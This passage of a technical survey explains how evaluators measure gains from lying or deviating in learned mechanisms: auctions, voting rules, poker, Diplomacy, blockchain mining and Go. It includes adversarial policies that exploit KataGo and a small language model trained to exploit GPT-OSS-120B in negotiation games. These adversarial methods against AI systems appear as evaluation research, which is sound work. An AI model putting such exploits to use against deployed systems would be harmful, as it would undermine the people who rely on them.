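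The sampled slope is still wrong after averaging over many rivals. Suppose the rival's bid is uniform between 0 and 1. A bidder with value v who bids b then earns b(v − b) on average, and the true slope is v − 2b. In a sample of rivals, the slope is −1 for each rival the bidder beats and 0 for the rest, which averages to −b. The missing part, v − b, comes from the extra auctions that a slightly higher bid would win. With v = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the true slope is 0.4 and the sampled slope is −0.2, so the search lowers the bid when it should raise it. This matters most for interim gains, where the deviator needs a report that does well on average. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) points out that following sampled slopes in a first-price auction pushes every bid down to zero.

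Kohring and colleagues remove the jump by dividing the item among the bidders. Bidder i receives the share exp(bᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ/λ) and pays the same share of the price. A small λ gives almost everything to the highest bidder, as in the real auction. A bidder just below the rival now gets a small share, and the slope correctly points towards a higher bid. Because the smoothed auction has slightly different payoffs, an evaluator who searches in it should score the chosen misreport in the real auction. Otherwise the measured gain may not be obtainable, and it is no longer a proven lower bound.

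Learned auctions such as RegretNet have smooth outputs, but these can be almost flat in some places and very steep in others. A search with small steps may end before it crosses a flat region, while one with large steps may jump over a narrow peak. ALGnet's original search seems to have had the first problem. RegretFormer's may have the second, since a search with a step size of 0.1 found a regret of 0.011 even with 1,000 starting points and 2,000 moves, while one with a step size of 0.001 found 0.144 with far fewer of both. RegretFormer's training also used a step size of 0.1, so it may have produced a network whose profitable lies are hard to find with large steps in particular. Running the search at several step sizes and keeping the best misreport for each profile guards against both problems.

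### Checks and better starting points

You et al. propose a check that works without gradients and considers only lies about one item at a time. For each of the ten items, the evaluator tries 1,000 bids while keeping the other nine values honest, which takes 10,000 evaluations per bidder and profile. The gain from the best of these lies is a lower bound on the bidder's regret, because lies about several items at once might gain more.

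For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, this bound is 0.00217. The original search found only 0.00156, so it missed even some lies about a single item. The check took about five minutes. However, a search can nearly match the bound and still miss larger gains. With five bidders, the bound is 0.00249 and the original search found 0.00248, but longer searches found 0.00524.

A second quick estimate adds up the best gains from lying about each item separately. You et al. call this item-wise regret. It can be too high or too low. Suppose lying about either of two items lowers the same fee by 1, and lying about both lowers it no further. The sum is 2, but the true regret is 1. If the fee falls by 1 only when the bidder lies about both items, the sum is 0 and the true regret is still 1. In ALGnet with two items, the sum was close to the true regret for two and five bidders, but for one bidder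 it was 0.00036, compared with a true regret of 0.00028. With three bidders and ten items, it was 0.00628, about a third above the best search result.

The single-item lies serve mainly as starting points for gradient ascent. One starting point combines the best lie for every item, and each of the others uses the best lie for one item and honest values for the rest. Ten items therefore give 11 starting points, which were enough for RegretNet and ALGnet. For RegretFormer, You and colleagues added 80 noisy copies of the combined lie, 80 noisy copies of the honest report and 80 random reports, for 251 in total. This guided search produced the figures in the last column of the first table.

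With two items, the guided search came within 0.00001 of the exhaustive grid's result, and for five bidders it took 0.15 hours instead of 86. With five bidders and ten items, it found a regret of 0.00525 in ALGnet in 1.19 hours. A search with 1,000 random starting points and 2,000 moves found 0.00524 in 216.9 hours. You et al. call this second figure "near optimal", but it is also a search result. Because the two searches start from very different places, their agreement makes a large underestimate less likely, but both follow slopes and could overlook the same narrow peak. RegretFormer with ten items has no such comparison, so its true regret could be higher still.

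Ivanov and colleagues had looked for this kind of underestimate in RegretFormer and found none. They took the best lies against two other learned auctions and tried them on RegretFormer. With three bidders and ten items, lies from either auction gained 0.00178, less than the 0.00222 that RegretFormer's own search found. They also trained a RegretNet to imitate RegretFormer and used the lies that worked against the imitation. Those gained 0.00258, only slightly more than the 0.00238 that RegretFormer's own search found in this test.

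Borrowed lies are a weak test because they often fail against a different network. Lies found against RegretFormer gained only 0.00012 in RegretNet, where RegretNet's own search found 0.00198. Lies found against the imitation gained 0.027 in the imitation itself, about ten times what they gained in RegretFormer. All these searches also used similar settings, so they could all miss the same lies. Borrowed lies were more useful when Ivanov and colleagues trained a third network, EquivariantNet, on auctions of several sizes, because lies found against the other networks gained more than those from its own search.

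For some auctions, revenue alone is enough to prove that the auction is not fully truthful. Rahme et al. restate a theorem that, with a single bidder whose values for the items add up, an auction with revenue P and regret R can be turned into a fully truthful one with revenue (√P − √R)². That revenue cannot exceed P*, the revenue of the best truthful auction, so whenever P is above P*, R is at least (√P − √P*)². For one bidder and two items with values uniform between 0 and 1, P* is about 0.55. You et al. measured a RegretFormer auction that earned 0.575, so its regret must be at least about 0.0003. This bound requires no search for a lie; the guided search found a regret of 0.00171. The check works only when the optimal revenue is known, and whether the theorem extends to several bidders under ex-post regret is an open problem.

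The same theorem shows why small errors in estimating regret matter to a seller. With revenue of 1 and regret of 0.001, the conversion guarantees truthful revenue of about 0.94. If the true regret is 0.004, it guarantees only about 0.88.

### Searching without slopes

An evaluator needs another method when payoffs are discontinuous, when reports come from a short list, or when the mechanism's workings are hidden. If a report consists of one or two numbers, a grid search is usually simplest. For small networks, integer programming can replace the search and certify the maximum gain from misreporting.

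*Evolution strategies* can search over more numbers. They add random noise to a bid, or to the parameters of a network that chooses bids, and then shift the bid or parameters in the directions that earned more. Because they compare payoffs at different points, they can detect a jump in payoff that a slope would miss. They need many payoff evaluations for each shift, 64 by default in the algorithm that Kohring and colleagues tested. In a small single-item auction, one iteration took 0.16 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for one that used slopes in the smoothed auction.

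In advertising, an evaluator may be able to submit bids and observe results without seeing the auction's code. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* treats each bid in a finite list as an option with an unknown average payoff. Its algorithm, like others in its family, concentrates trials on the bids that could still have the highest average payoff, so it uses few auctions to test poor bids. The measured payoffs are noisy averages, so selection bias is a problem again, and the evaluator should score the chosen bid on held-out profiles.

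Slopes are also impractical when a report changes the mechanism itself. *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (Reusche and Della Penna, 2021) trains a new auction on every set of bids, so a lie affects the outcome through an entire training run. The paper restricts each item's value to 0 or 1, lists all of one bidder's possible misreports, and trains a separate auction for each.

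### Training a network to misreport

A gradient search starts again for every type profile, even when it has just solved a nearly identical one. Rahme and colleagues instead train a *misreporter*, a network that takes a whole type profile and returns a lie for each bidder. They train it to maximise the bidders' average payoff from these lies. In ALGnet, they update the misreporter 100 times for every update of the auction. Early in training, they also often restart the misreporter from scratch, which they found speeds up learning.

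A misreporter network is most useful during training, when the auction keeps changing and needs a new regret estimate after every update. In a final test of ex-post regret, it will probably do worse on most profiles than a thorough separate search, because one network must produce good lies for all of them. This lowers the regret estimate. An evaluator can reduce the error by starting gradient ascent from the network's lies.

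A trained misreporter has a clearer advantage when the deviator has limited information, because the evaluator can choose the network's inputs. ALGnet's misreporter takes every bidder's type as input, so it estimates an ex-post gain, whereas a network given only its own bidder's type estimates an interim gain.

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to misreport one voter's preferences under eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received the voter's preferences and one of six kinds of poll information, such as the number of first-place votes for each candidate or the winner of every head-to-head contest. It then chose a ranking to submit. Its score was the voter's average gain over honest voting, divided by the difference in utility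 between the voter's most and least preferred candidates.

For comparison, Holliday and colleagues computed the gain of an ideal manipulator who knows every vote and tries every ranking. This is an expected ex-post gain, while the networks' scores are closer to interim gains for a voter who has seen a poll. The two measures can rank voting rules differently. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, gave the ideal manipulator substantial gains but was quite resistant to networks with limited information. The Borda count, which awards points by position in each ranking, was highly manipulable even by networks that knew only the winner of each head-to-head contest.

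Holliday and colleagues also found that manipulating Stable Voting, a recent rule based on head-to-head contests, takes a larger network than manipulating Borda. An evaluator who trained only small networks could therefore mistake a rule that is hard to exploit for one that offers no gain.

They tested each network on at least 4,096 profiles, about 36,000 on average, and stopped when the standard error of the mean gain fell below 0.0005. Their headline results use the best network of any size. If they chose that network using the same test scores, selection bias raises the result, but with 26 sizes and such small errors the effect should be no more than about 0.001 on average.

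The training method can lower the estimate much further. Holliday and colleagues labelled the rankings that were optimal on each full profile and trained the networks to choose a labelled one. The ranking that is most often optimal may still have a poor average payoff. Suppose a lie gains 0.1 in 60 percent of the profiles that fit a poll and loses 0.5 in the other 40 percent. The lie is better than honesty more often than not, but it loses 0.14 on average. When voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks had negative average gains under three of the rules. A voter can always get a gain of zero by being honest, so a negative score reflects a failure of learning, and the true interim gain may be zero or positive.

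The gap between a network and the ideal manipulator therefore has two causes, missing information and imperfect learning. The networks captured a shrinking share of the ideal gain as the number of candidates rose from three to six, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much each cause contributed. For simple polls, an evaluator can separate the two by sampling. Holliday and colleagues note that if a poll reveals only the order of the candidates by first-place votes, an evaluator can quickly collect many profiles that match it. The ranking with the highest average payoff over those profiles would give the best gain available with that information, and any remaining shortfall would be due to imperfect learning.

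Holliday and colleagues' method becomes infeasible beyond six candidates because the network needs one output for each possible ranking, or 720 outputs for six candidates and 5,040 for seven. They plan to use reinforcement learning for larger elections.

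## Training a deviator when behaviour unfolds over time

A voter or bidder submits one report and the outcome follows at once, but a driver who enters a false destination still has to drive to the real one. The evaluator therefore has to search for a report and a policy together. Researchers usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, observes the payoffs and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more.

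### Turning the other agents into an environment

If the evaluator freezes the other agents' policies, those agents become part of the deviator's surroundings, much like traffic lights. Let x be the state of the environment, including the other agents' types and anything they remember. Let a be the deviator's action and b the actions of everyone else. The rules of the environment give the probability P(x′ | x, a, b) of moving to a new state x′. After the deviator reports r, the mechanism assigns the others policies that choose b with probability πᵣ(b | x). The deviator then faces

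Pᵣ(x′ | x, a) = Σ_b πᵣ(b | x) P(x′ | x, a, b).

Only the deviator still has choices to make, so ordinary single-agent training applies. Timbers and colleagues point out that an optimal policy for this single-agent problem is exactly a best response.

The report becomes the deviator's first action. Suppose a driver going to the airport reports the stadium as their destination. The service uses the reported destination to decide where to send the other cars, but the driver's payoff still depends on how long it takes to reach the airport. If the code computed the payoff from the reported destination, it would train the driver to reach the stadium quickly, and the result would not measure the gain from lying.

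The procedure has a search part and a separate scoring part:

```
SETUP
  freeze the mechanism M and every policy it can assign

EPISODE(report rule, policy, seed)
  draw the deviator's type t and the others' types s
  r = report rule(t)
  own, others = M(r, s)
  run the environment:
      the deviator follows its policy
      (which may ignore "own")
      the other agents follow "others"
  return the deviator's total payoff, computed from t

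SEARCH
  repeat until the training budget runs out:
      run EPISODE with a new training seed
      adjust the report rule and policy to raise the payoff
  freeze the report rule and the policy

SCORE
  for each held-out seed k:
      g[k] = EPISODE(learned report rule, learned policy, k)
           - EPISODE(honest report, assigned policy, k)
  return the average of g
```

The search for a deviation can use shortcuts that would be unacceptable when scoring it. It can give the deviator extra reward for trying unusual actions, replace the other agents with an approximation that takes less compute, or draw rare types more often than the prior does. These shortcuts affect only which deviation the search finds. The scoring run has to use the real payoffs, the frozen policies and the prior, so that its average is an unbiased estimate of a gain that an agent could obtain. A clearly negative score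 means that the search has failed, as it did for some of the voting networks of Holliday and colleagues.

### Handling types and reports

The evaluator can train a separate deviator for each true type, or one network that takes the type as an input. Separate deviators each have an easier problem to learn. A shared network needs only one training run and can reuse what it learns across types, such as a shortcut past the station that helps drivers with many destinations. However, a type with a probability of one in a thousand supplies only a thousandth of the shared network's training data. If the network plays poorly for that type, the average interim gain hardly changes, but the evaluator can underestimate the worst-type gain. The evaluator can reduce this problem by drawing the deviator's types evenly during training and drawing the other agents' types conditional on the deviator's.

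The evaluator has a similar choice for reports. If the list of possible reports is short, the evaluator can fix each false report in turn, train a policy to exploit it, and keep the best combination. With 20 possible destinations, one run for every pair of true and false destinations takes 380 runs. Learning the report and the policy together takes much less compute, but the deviator can stop lying too early. Suppose it needs to reach the airport and starts with the assigned policy. If it reports "stadium", it will drive to the stadium and get a terrible result, so it may stop lying long before it discovers that lying and then ignoring the directions saves four minutes.

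A compromise is to choose reports at random early in training and give the policy both the true type and the report as inputs. The policy then learns to exploit every lie before the evaluator compares them. Random choice covers a list of 20 destinations well but will miss most useful combinations when a report consists of ten numbers. For such reports, the deviator has to learn which report to send, and it makes sense to repeat the search from several starting points.

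### What the deviator may see and remember

A best response is defined with the other agents' policies held fixed, so the evaluator can let the deviator query their frozen networks as often as it likes without changing the quantity being measured. Letting the deviator see the other agents' private types before it reports does change that quantity, from an interim gain to an ex-post one. This can happen by accident, because a simulator holds all the types in memory and a programmer may pass its full state to the deviator. That state may also include future random events drawn in advance. For example, a deviating driver could learn of an accident ten minutes before it happens and obtain a gain that no real driver could.

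The deviator may still infer hidden information from what it observes. In poker, Timbers and colleagues' method calculates how likely each possible opposing hand is, given the bets so far and the opponent's known policy. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, always bets with a strong one, and bets a quarter of the time with a weak one. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80 percent. The deviator draws hands with these probabilities when it simulates the rest of the game, without ever seeing the real cards. This works only if the program can list all the hidden possibilities, which is easy for two cards but infeasible for the destinations of a thousand drivers.

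This kind of inference requires memory, because any earlier move by another agent may have revealed something about its type. In general, the best policy therefore depends on everything the deviator has observed. Giving the deviator too little memory can only lower the estimated gain. The evaluator can safely leave out the history only when the current observation contains everything relevant to the future. That includes the deviator's own report, because the same traffic jam may develop differently depending on which lie the deviator told.

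### Learning values, learning policies and looking ahead

Value-based methods train a network to predict the payoff from each available action, and the deviator takes the action with the highest prediction. They can reuse old episodes many times, which reduces the amount of simulation needed, but the list of actions has to be short enough to compare them all. Some evaluators use predictions from such a network, called a *critic*, in place of a scoring run, so the network's errors carry over into the estimate. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when it has led to a better payoff than expected. They can handle continuous actions and very long lists of actions, but they usually need new episodes after every update. Search methods simulate possible continuations before each move, so they need a simulator that can start from any state.

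In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used a value-based deviator to test Solly, a program that plays a reduced form of the bluffing game Liar's Poker at the level of elite human players. Each player holds hidden digits, and players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s". When all the other players challenge a bid, the bidder can end the round or bid once more. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the final bid is correct and pays each opponent one unit if it is not.

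In the version with three players and three digits each, Dewey and colleagues put frozen copies of Solly in two of the seats and trained a deviator in the third for a million steps. They trained a separate deviator for each seat, as an evaluator might for each type. The deviators earned about 1.0 units per round against copies from very early in Solly's training and about 0.25 against later copies. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. Payoffs sum to zero when three copies of Solly play each other, so the deviators' average earnings across the seats also estimate Solly's exploitability. The deviators earned similar amounts in all three seats, but their gains may have differed because the score does not subtract what Solly itself would earn in each seat.

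A deviator with hidden layers four times as large did no better, so the original network was probably large enough. But both versions learned in the same way and may have missed the same bluffs, so Dewey and colleagues describe the score as a lower bound. They also averaged the last ten evaluations of each run to avoid the selection bias of picking the highest.

The trained deviator gave clearer evidence than human opponents did. In the two-player game, it beat Solly by 12 dollars per 100 hands over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 3. Elite human players beat Solly by 4 dollars per 100 hands, but they played only 100 hands and the standard error was 10, so their result is consistent with no advantage.

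A value-based deviator would be impractical in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders for all their armies and reveal them simultaneously, because each turn has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a deviator that looks one turn ahead. On each turn, the deviator samples some candidate orders for itself and several sets of orders from the other players' frozen policies. It works out the position each combination would produce, uses a network to predict its payoff from there, and plays the candidate with the highest average predicted payoff. It tests every candidate against the same sampled orders, so no candidate scores higher merely because it was tested against weaker play.

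The strongest version took its candidates from both the target's own policy and a network trained to imitate human players. One such deviator won 48 percent of its games against six copies of the target. A seventh copy would have won about 14 percent, so the gain is about 34 percentage points.

Looking one turn ahead can miss deviations that need more than one step, because Anthony and colleagues value each new position as if the deviator will go back to the target's policy afterwards. A first step that helps only when followed by a second unusual step will look bad. In the traffic example, a slow side street may lead to an empty motorway that the assigned policy never uses. The search assumes the driver will return to the assigned route after the side street, so it will reject the side street even if taking both roads is the fastest way to the airport.

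A weak search for deviations can also make training look more successful than it is. While Anthony and colleagues trained their Diplomacy agents, the gain found by the strongest deviator changed little, but a weaker deviator gained less and less. The weaker one sampled only a few opposing orders and did not use the target's own networks to choose its moves. An evaluator who saw only its results might have concluded that training was removing the incentive to deviate, when it was mostly making profitable deviations harder to find.

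### How much of the true gain learned deviators find

Timbers and colleagues tested a learned deviator against crude poker players. The deviator combines a neural network with search. Before each move, it simulates many continuations, drawing the opponent's replies from its real policy. The network learns to predict the final payoffs and to imitate the moves the search selected.

The 2022 revision considerably changes the 2020 version's results for limit Texas hold'em. The table gives winnings in big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.

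| Opponent | Largest possible | Learned deviator, 2020 | Learned deviator, 2022 | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 (69%) | 2.27 (97%) | 2.31 (99%) |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 (99%) | 7.96 (90%) | 5.69 (65%) |

The revised deviator does much better against the caller and somewhat worse against the random player. Local best response is still slightly ahead against the caller because it assumes that its opponent never bets, which is true of the caller but not of the random player. Each result is a lower bound, so an evaluator can run both methods and keep the better deviation, as long as they score it on a new set of games.

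Results were more consistent in small games. The revised deviator won 98 percent of the possible amount against a random player in Leduc poker. Timbers and colleagues also tested it in seven small games against opponents only partly trained by a standard equilibrium-finding algorithm, and it found 94.9 to 99.9 percent of the possible gain. These opponents are a better test than a player who always calls because they react to the state of the game, but they are still far simpler than the policies for which an evaluator would need a learned deviator.

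The method's settings matter much more against a strong opponent. With 56 bet sizes available throughout the hand, local best response won 0.76 big blinds per hand from Slumbot, a leading no-limit poker program. When the evaluators made the method check or call in the first two betting rounds, its winnings rose to 3.76. With the same restriction and fewer bet sizes, it won 4.02. A true best response cannot benefit from losing options, so the unrestricted search was missing most of the gain. Its assumption that no more bets will follow is probably most harmful early in a hand, when most of the betting is still to come.

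Timbers and colleagues' learned deviator had no such restriction and won 1.26 big blinds per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. Without any poker-specific tuning, it won more than the unrestricted version of local best response, but less than a third as much as the tuned version. The comparison is approximate because the reconstruction may differ slightly from the original program.

### Mining against a known optimum

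Blockchain mining provides a check on a more practical problem, since miners can profit by departing from the prescribed protocol. Bitcoin miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared chain, and each block that stays in the chain earns its miner a reward. The protocol requires miners to publish new blocks immediately. If they all comply, a miner with 30 percent of the computing power expects 30 percent of the rewards. In *selfish mining*, a miner keeps new blocks secret and publishes them later, when they can displace blocks that honest miners have worked on.

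In *SquirRL*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a deviator to look for such strategies while all the other miners were honest. At each step the deviator can wait, publish enough blocks to overtake the public chain, publish enough to tie with it, or abandon its secret blocks. It observes the lengths of the secret and public branches and whether a tie is possible or under way. Earlier researchers had shown that this information is sufficient and had computed the optimal strategy exactly, so Hou and colleagues could compare their result with the true maximum.

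For miners with more than 25 percent of the computing power, the learned strategy earned within 1 percent of the optimum. With less than 25 percent, the deviator learned to mine honestly. Hou and colleagues needed little tuning for this result. In one test setting, a value-based learner converged in about 100,000 steps, while PPO, a policy-gradient method, took about ten times as many.

An error of 1 percent can still matter near the point where deviating becomes profitable. Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain*, list a threshold of 25 percent found by SquirRL and one of 23.2 percent from an exact solution. If both figures rest on the same assumptions about ties, a miner with 24 percent of the mining power could make a small profit that SquirRL missed. The reward would be only slightly higher than from honest mining, so a small error could make the gain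 look like zero.

Learned deviators are more useful where the exact solution no longer applies. That solution assumes that a miner's share of the computing power stays constant. When Hou and colleagues let the share fluctuate and showed the deviator its current value, the deviator did about as well as the standard solution under small fluctuations and better under large ones. Li and colleagues describe a later system, WeRLman, that accounts for occasional transactions with very high fees. These fees make up more of a miner's income as the fixed reward per block falls over the years. WeRLman found profitable deviations for miners with 20 percent of the power after three halvings of the block reward, and for miners with 12 percent after five.

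SquirRL also found a deviation that combined dishonest mining with dishonest voting. Ethereum's developers had planned a system in which participants vote to make blocks permanent, and a proof showed that honest voting was an equilibrium if no participant controlled a third of the votes. Hou and colleagues let their deviator choose how to mine as well as how to vote in a simplified version of this system. It built a secret chain, waited while some honest participants voted for the public one, and then released enough blocks to make its own chain longer. The remaining votes went to the deviator's chain, and the participants who had voted earlier paid a penalty. This raised the deviator's share of the voting rewards by up to 30 percent over honest behaviour. The proof was still correct for voting alone, but it didn't cover a participant who could also withhold blocks.

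When Hou and colleagues added a second strategic miner, their first model had the strategic miners always act after seeing the honest miner's move. A deviator with 20 percent of the power earned slightly less than an honest miner with the same power would, because acting later lowered its earnings even if it used the honest strategy. An evaluator can catch this timing error before training by making the deviator follow the prescribed policy and checking that its gain is zero, apart from sampling error.

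Hou and colleagues corrected the model by giving the miners several turns between new blocks, so that a strategic miner could imitate an honest one exactly and still react to published blocks. This spaced rewards further apart, and PPO learned poorly with its default settings. To help it learn, they lengthened the gap between blocks gradually, trained for longer and gave distant rewards more weight. They also started episodes from positions that selfish miners had already created, and for part of the training they gave the deviator a small extra reward for withholding blocks. This extra reward is harmless if the scoring run leaves it out. Without such changes to training, a deviator may settle on honest behaviour because it is easier to learn.

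### Where the search starts

A deviator that starts from the prescribed policy plays competently from the first episode, so it can quickly find small improvements. However, its search may stay close to behaviour the designers already know. Starting from random play avoids this bias, but the deviator may then lose every game and learn nothing. Timbers and colleagues suspect this happened in their chess experiment.

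Timbers and colleagues avoided this problem in Go by making the opponent stronger in stages. The opponents were AlphaZero-style programs, which choose moves by simulating continuations. When the deviator trained from the beginning against opponents that used 800 simulations per move, it won only about 20 percent of games against one program and 40 percent against another. Two identical players each win half their games on average, so neither result was a profitable deviation. Timbers and colleagues then trained the deviator against an opponent with one simulation per move and raised the number in steps to 800. They report a win rate of around 90 percent. Another group, reading the same graph, put it at 90 percent against an opponent without search and 65 percent against one with 800 simulations. Even 65 percent is well above half, so training in stages found a profitable deviation that training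 against the full-strength opponent had missed.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) applied a similar method to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They froze KataGo and trained a deviator starting from random weights. The deviator first faced early versions of KataGo and then later ones with more search. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it learned only from its own turns. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

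The first deviator tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the deviator was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo used no search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The deviator lost all 1,000 games played under that rule, so an evaluator who had stopped there would have reported no violation.

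Repeating the training against the patched program exposed a completely different weakness. The new deviator lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It beat the original KataGo in 97.3 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. With KataGo examining ten million positions per move, the deviator still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the deviator took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

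Amateurs can beat this deviator at Go, so its success against KataGo is a poor guide to how it would do against other opponents. But a best response needs to beat only the policies it faces. Another copy of KataGo would win about half its games, so the deviator's win rate of 97.3 percent is a gain of about 47 percentage points. No deviator could gain more than about 50 points, so this lower bound is close to the maximum and the search gap must be small.

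A deviator's result applies only to the policies it trained against. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined versions of KataGo that had trained on examples of the ring attack. One version never lost to the original deviator. After further training against that version, the deviator changed its strategy only slightly and won 92 percent of games against it. Testing a new version of a system with an old deviator can therefore make a small repair look complete.

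Tseng and colleagues also alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest deviator and training the deviator to beat the latest KataGo. The deviators in rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against their targets, but the final deviator beat every version of KataGo, including those three. The earlier poor results therefore did not necessarily mean that those versions were harder to exploit. Tseng and colleagues think that the earlier deviators had become stuck on strategies that small changes could not improve.

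Starting training from a different checkpoint revealed a weakness that further training of the same deviator had not. Most of Tseng and colleagues' deviators began as copies of the one that used the ring attack, and they found variations of that attack. When the researchers started from a much earlier checkpoint, before that deviator had learned the ring attack, they found a new attack that makes KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. It beat a December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 percent of games at a moderate level of search, but worked less well when KataGo searched more. Researchers can look for different kinds of deviation with little compute by running the search from both early and late checkpoints.

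Training a system against many opponents can make it harder to exploit but still let a deviator gain. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies from several methods for two-player games, including two that train against a growing collection of earlier opponents. Almost all were harder to exploit than a policy trained without a learning opponent, but a PPO deviator still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

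### Deviators for language-model agents

The same construction works when the agents are language models, with messages as actions. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) tests models in games where both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by being greedy. In one game, each player's private hand determines how much a set of coins is worth to them. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how to divide the coins. A deviator can lie about its hand, make a greedy proposal, or do both, so a search for profitable deviations has to cover messages as well as proposals.

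There are far too many possible messages for a value-based method to compare, so Piche and colleagues use policy gradients. They run a group of games with the same random seed and make a player's actions in one game more likely if the player earned more in it than in the others. Because the players have the same luck in every game of a group, differences in payoff come from what they did. Anthony and colleagues used the same idea to compare orders in Diplomacy.

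Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at a low level of reasoning and trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, against it. The small model began to exploit the large one after about 50 training steps, even though language models start out fairly cooperative. It was trained only to maximise its own payoff, with no instruction to exploit its partner.

The same training found no way to exploit an agent that Piche and colleagues had trained to cooperate and punish greed. This is encouraging, since the method had succeeded against a larger model, but it is weaker evidence that the agent is robust than the earlier success was that the larger model is exploitable. This is because some attacks in the Go experiments also failed at first, then succeeded with a different starting point or longer training.

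Asking a strong model to find the best deviation, instead of training a deviator, can miss much of the possible gain. In a negotiation test from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer with 30 billion parameters that had trained on bargaining earned an average reward of 0.695 from a seller who begged for a quick deal. GPT-5.4, set to a high level of reasoning but without that training, earned 0.380, so an evaluator using it as the only deviator would have found little more than half the reward the trained buyer earned. Two other large models closed more deals than the trained buyer but got much less out of them.

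## A worked case: recommended policies in games with private types

A full reinforcement learning run is practical for testing one finished system, but takes too much compute to repeat after every small change during training. Guresti and colleagues therefore train their recommender, ReMBo, with critics that predict how much an agent would earn by deviating or by complying. In their larger games, they also use the critics for the final measurement. One of their test games is small enough to solve by hand, so we can compare the true gain with what ReMBo computes.

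The agents report their types once, and ReMBo publishes a recommended policy for each of them. Each policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state of the environment. The agents then play a *stochastic game*, a game with several steps in which their actions affect both their payoffs and the next state. The mechanism takes no further part and makes no payments, so it can discourage a deviation only through the policies it recommends to the other agents.

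### The training loss

ReMBo's training loss combines total welfare, the incentive to lie or disobey, and the incentive to stay out. In most experiments, each incentive term has 50 times the weight of the welfare term.

For the incentive to lie or disobey, ReMBo uses two predictions for each agent. Q(a, b) is the agent's total payoff if it takes action a now while the others take actions b, and it then acts as well as possible. H is its payoff from honesty and compliance. If others(r) stands for the actions that the mechanism gives the other agents after report r, the loss for one agent on one type profile is

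Σᵣ Σₐ max(0, Q(a, others(r)) − H).

If the predictions are exact, the largest term in this sum is the agent's gain from lying and disobeying together. But the loss adds up the gains from every profitable combination of a report and an action, so it can be much larger than the largest one.

### Chicken with two types

In Chicken, two players each choose to play Chicken, which means giving way, or Dare. In the version by Guresti and colleagues, each player is either risk averse (A) or risk taking (T), and a player's payoff depends on its own type and both actions:

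| Player's type and action | Other plays Chicken | Other plays Dare |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Chicken | 2 | 1 |
| A plays Dare | 3 | 0 |
| T plays Chicken | 1 | 0 |
| T plays Dare | 3 | 1 |

An A player does best by giving way to a player who dares, while a T player always does best by daring. Two A players therefore face the classic game of Chicken. (The paper's text describes two T players as the classic case, but its payoff tables show otherwise.)

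Suppose the types are independent and equally likely, and a recommender gives the following advice:

| Types of players 1 and 2 | Recommended actions | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | Dare, Chicken | 3 | 1 |
| A, T | Chicken, Dare | 1 | 3 |
| T, A | Dare, Chicken | 3 | 1 |
| T, T | Dare, Chicken | 3 | 0 |

The average total payoff is 3.75, which is the highest possible in this game.

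Player 2 can profit by lying when both players are A. An honest report earns 1. Reporting T changes the recommendation to Chicken for player 1 and Dare for player 2, and following it earns 3, a gain of 2. When player 1 is A and player 2 is T, an honest report already earns 3. When player 1 is T, player 2's report doesn't change the recommendation. The average gain from lying alone is (2 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

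Disobeying alone is profitable only when both players are T. In that case player 1 dares, so player 2 gets 0 from the recommended Chicken but would get 1 from Dare. If player 2 is A and player 1 dares, Chicken is already the best action. If player 2 is T and player 1 is A, player 2 already gets 3. The average gain from disobeying alone is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.25.

If player 2 can both lie and disobey, it gains 2 when both players are A and 1 when both are T, so its average gain is (2 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75. This equals the sum of the separate gains because lying and disobeying are profitable on different type profiles.

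Player 1 gets 3, the highest payoff in the game, on every profile except the one where it is A and player 2 is T. On that profile, it gets 1 if it reports honestly. If it reports T instead, the recommendation becomes Dare for player 1 and Chicken for player 2, and player 1 gets 3, so its average gain from lying is 2/4 = 0.5. Player 1 gains nothing by disobeying alone, because an A player should give way to a player who dares, and it gains no more by doing both than by lying alone.

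Guresti and colleagues define the gain as if the deviator knew the other agents' types when it chose its lie. In this example, that knowledge does not increase the gain. An A player can always report T, since the lie never lowers its payoff, and a T player can always report honestly and dare. The average interim gains are therefore also 0.5 and 0.75. Repeating the game does not change the gain per round, because the recommended policies are the same in every round.

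### The loss compared with the gain

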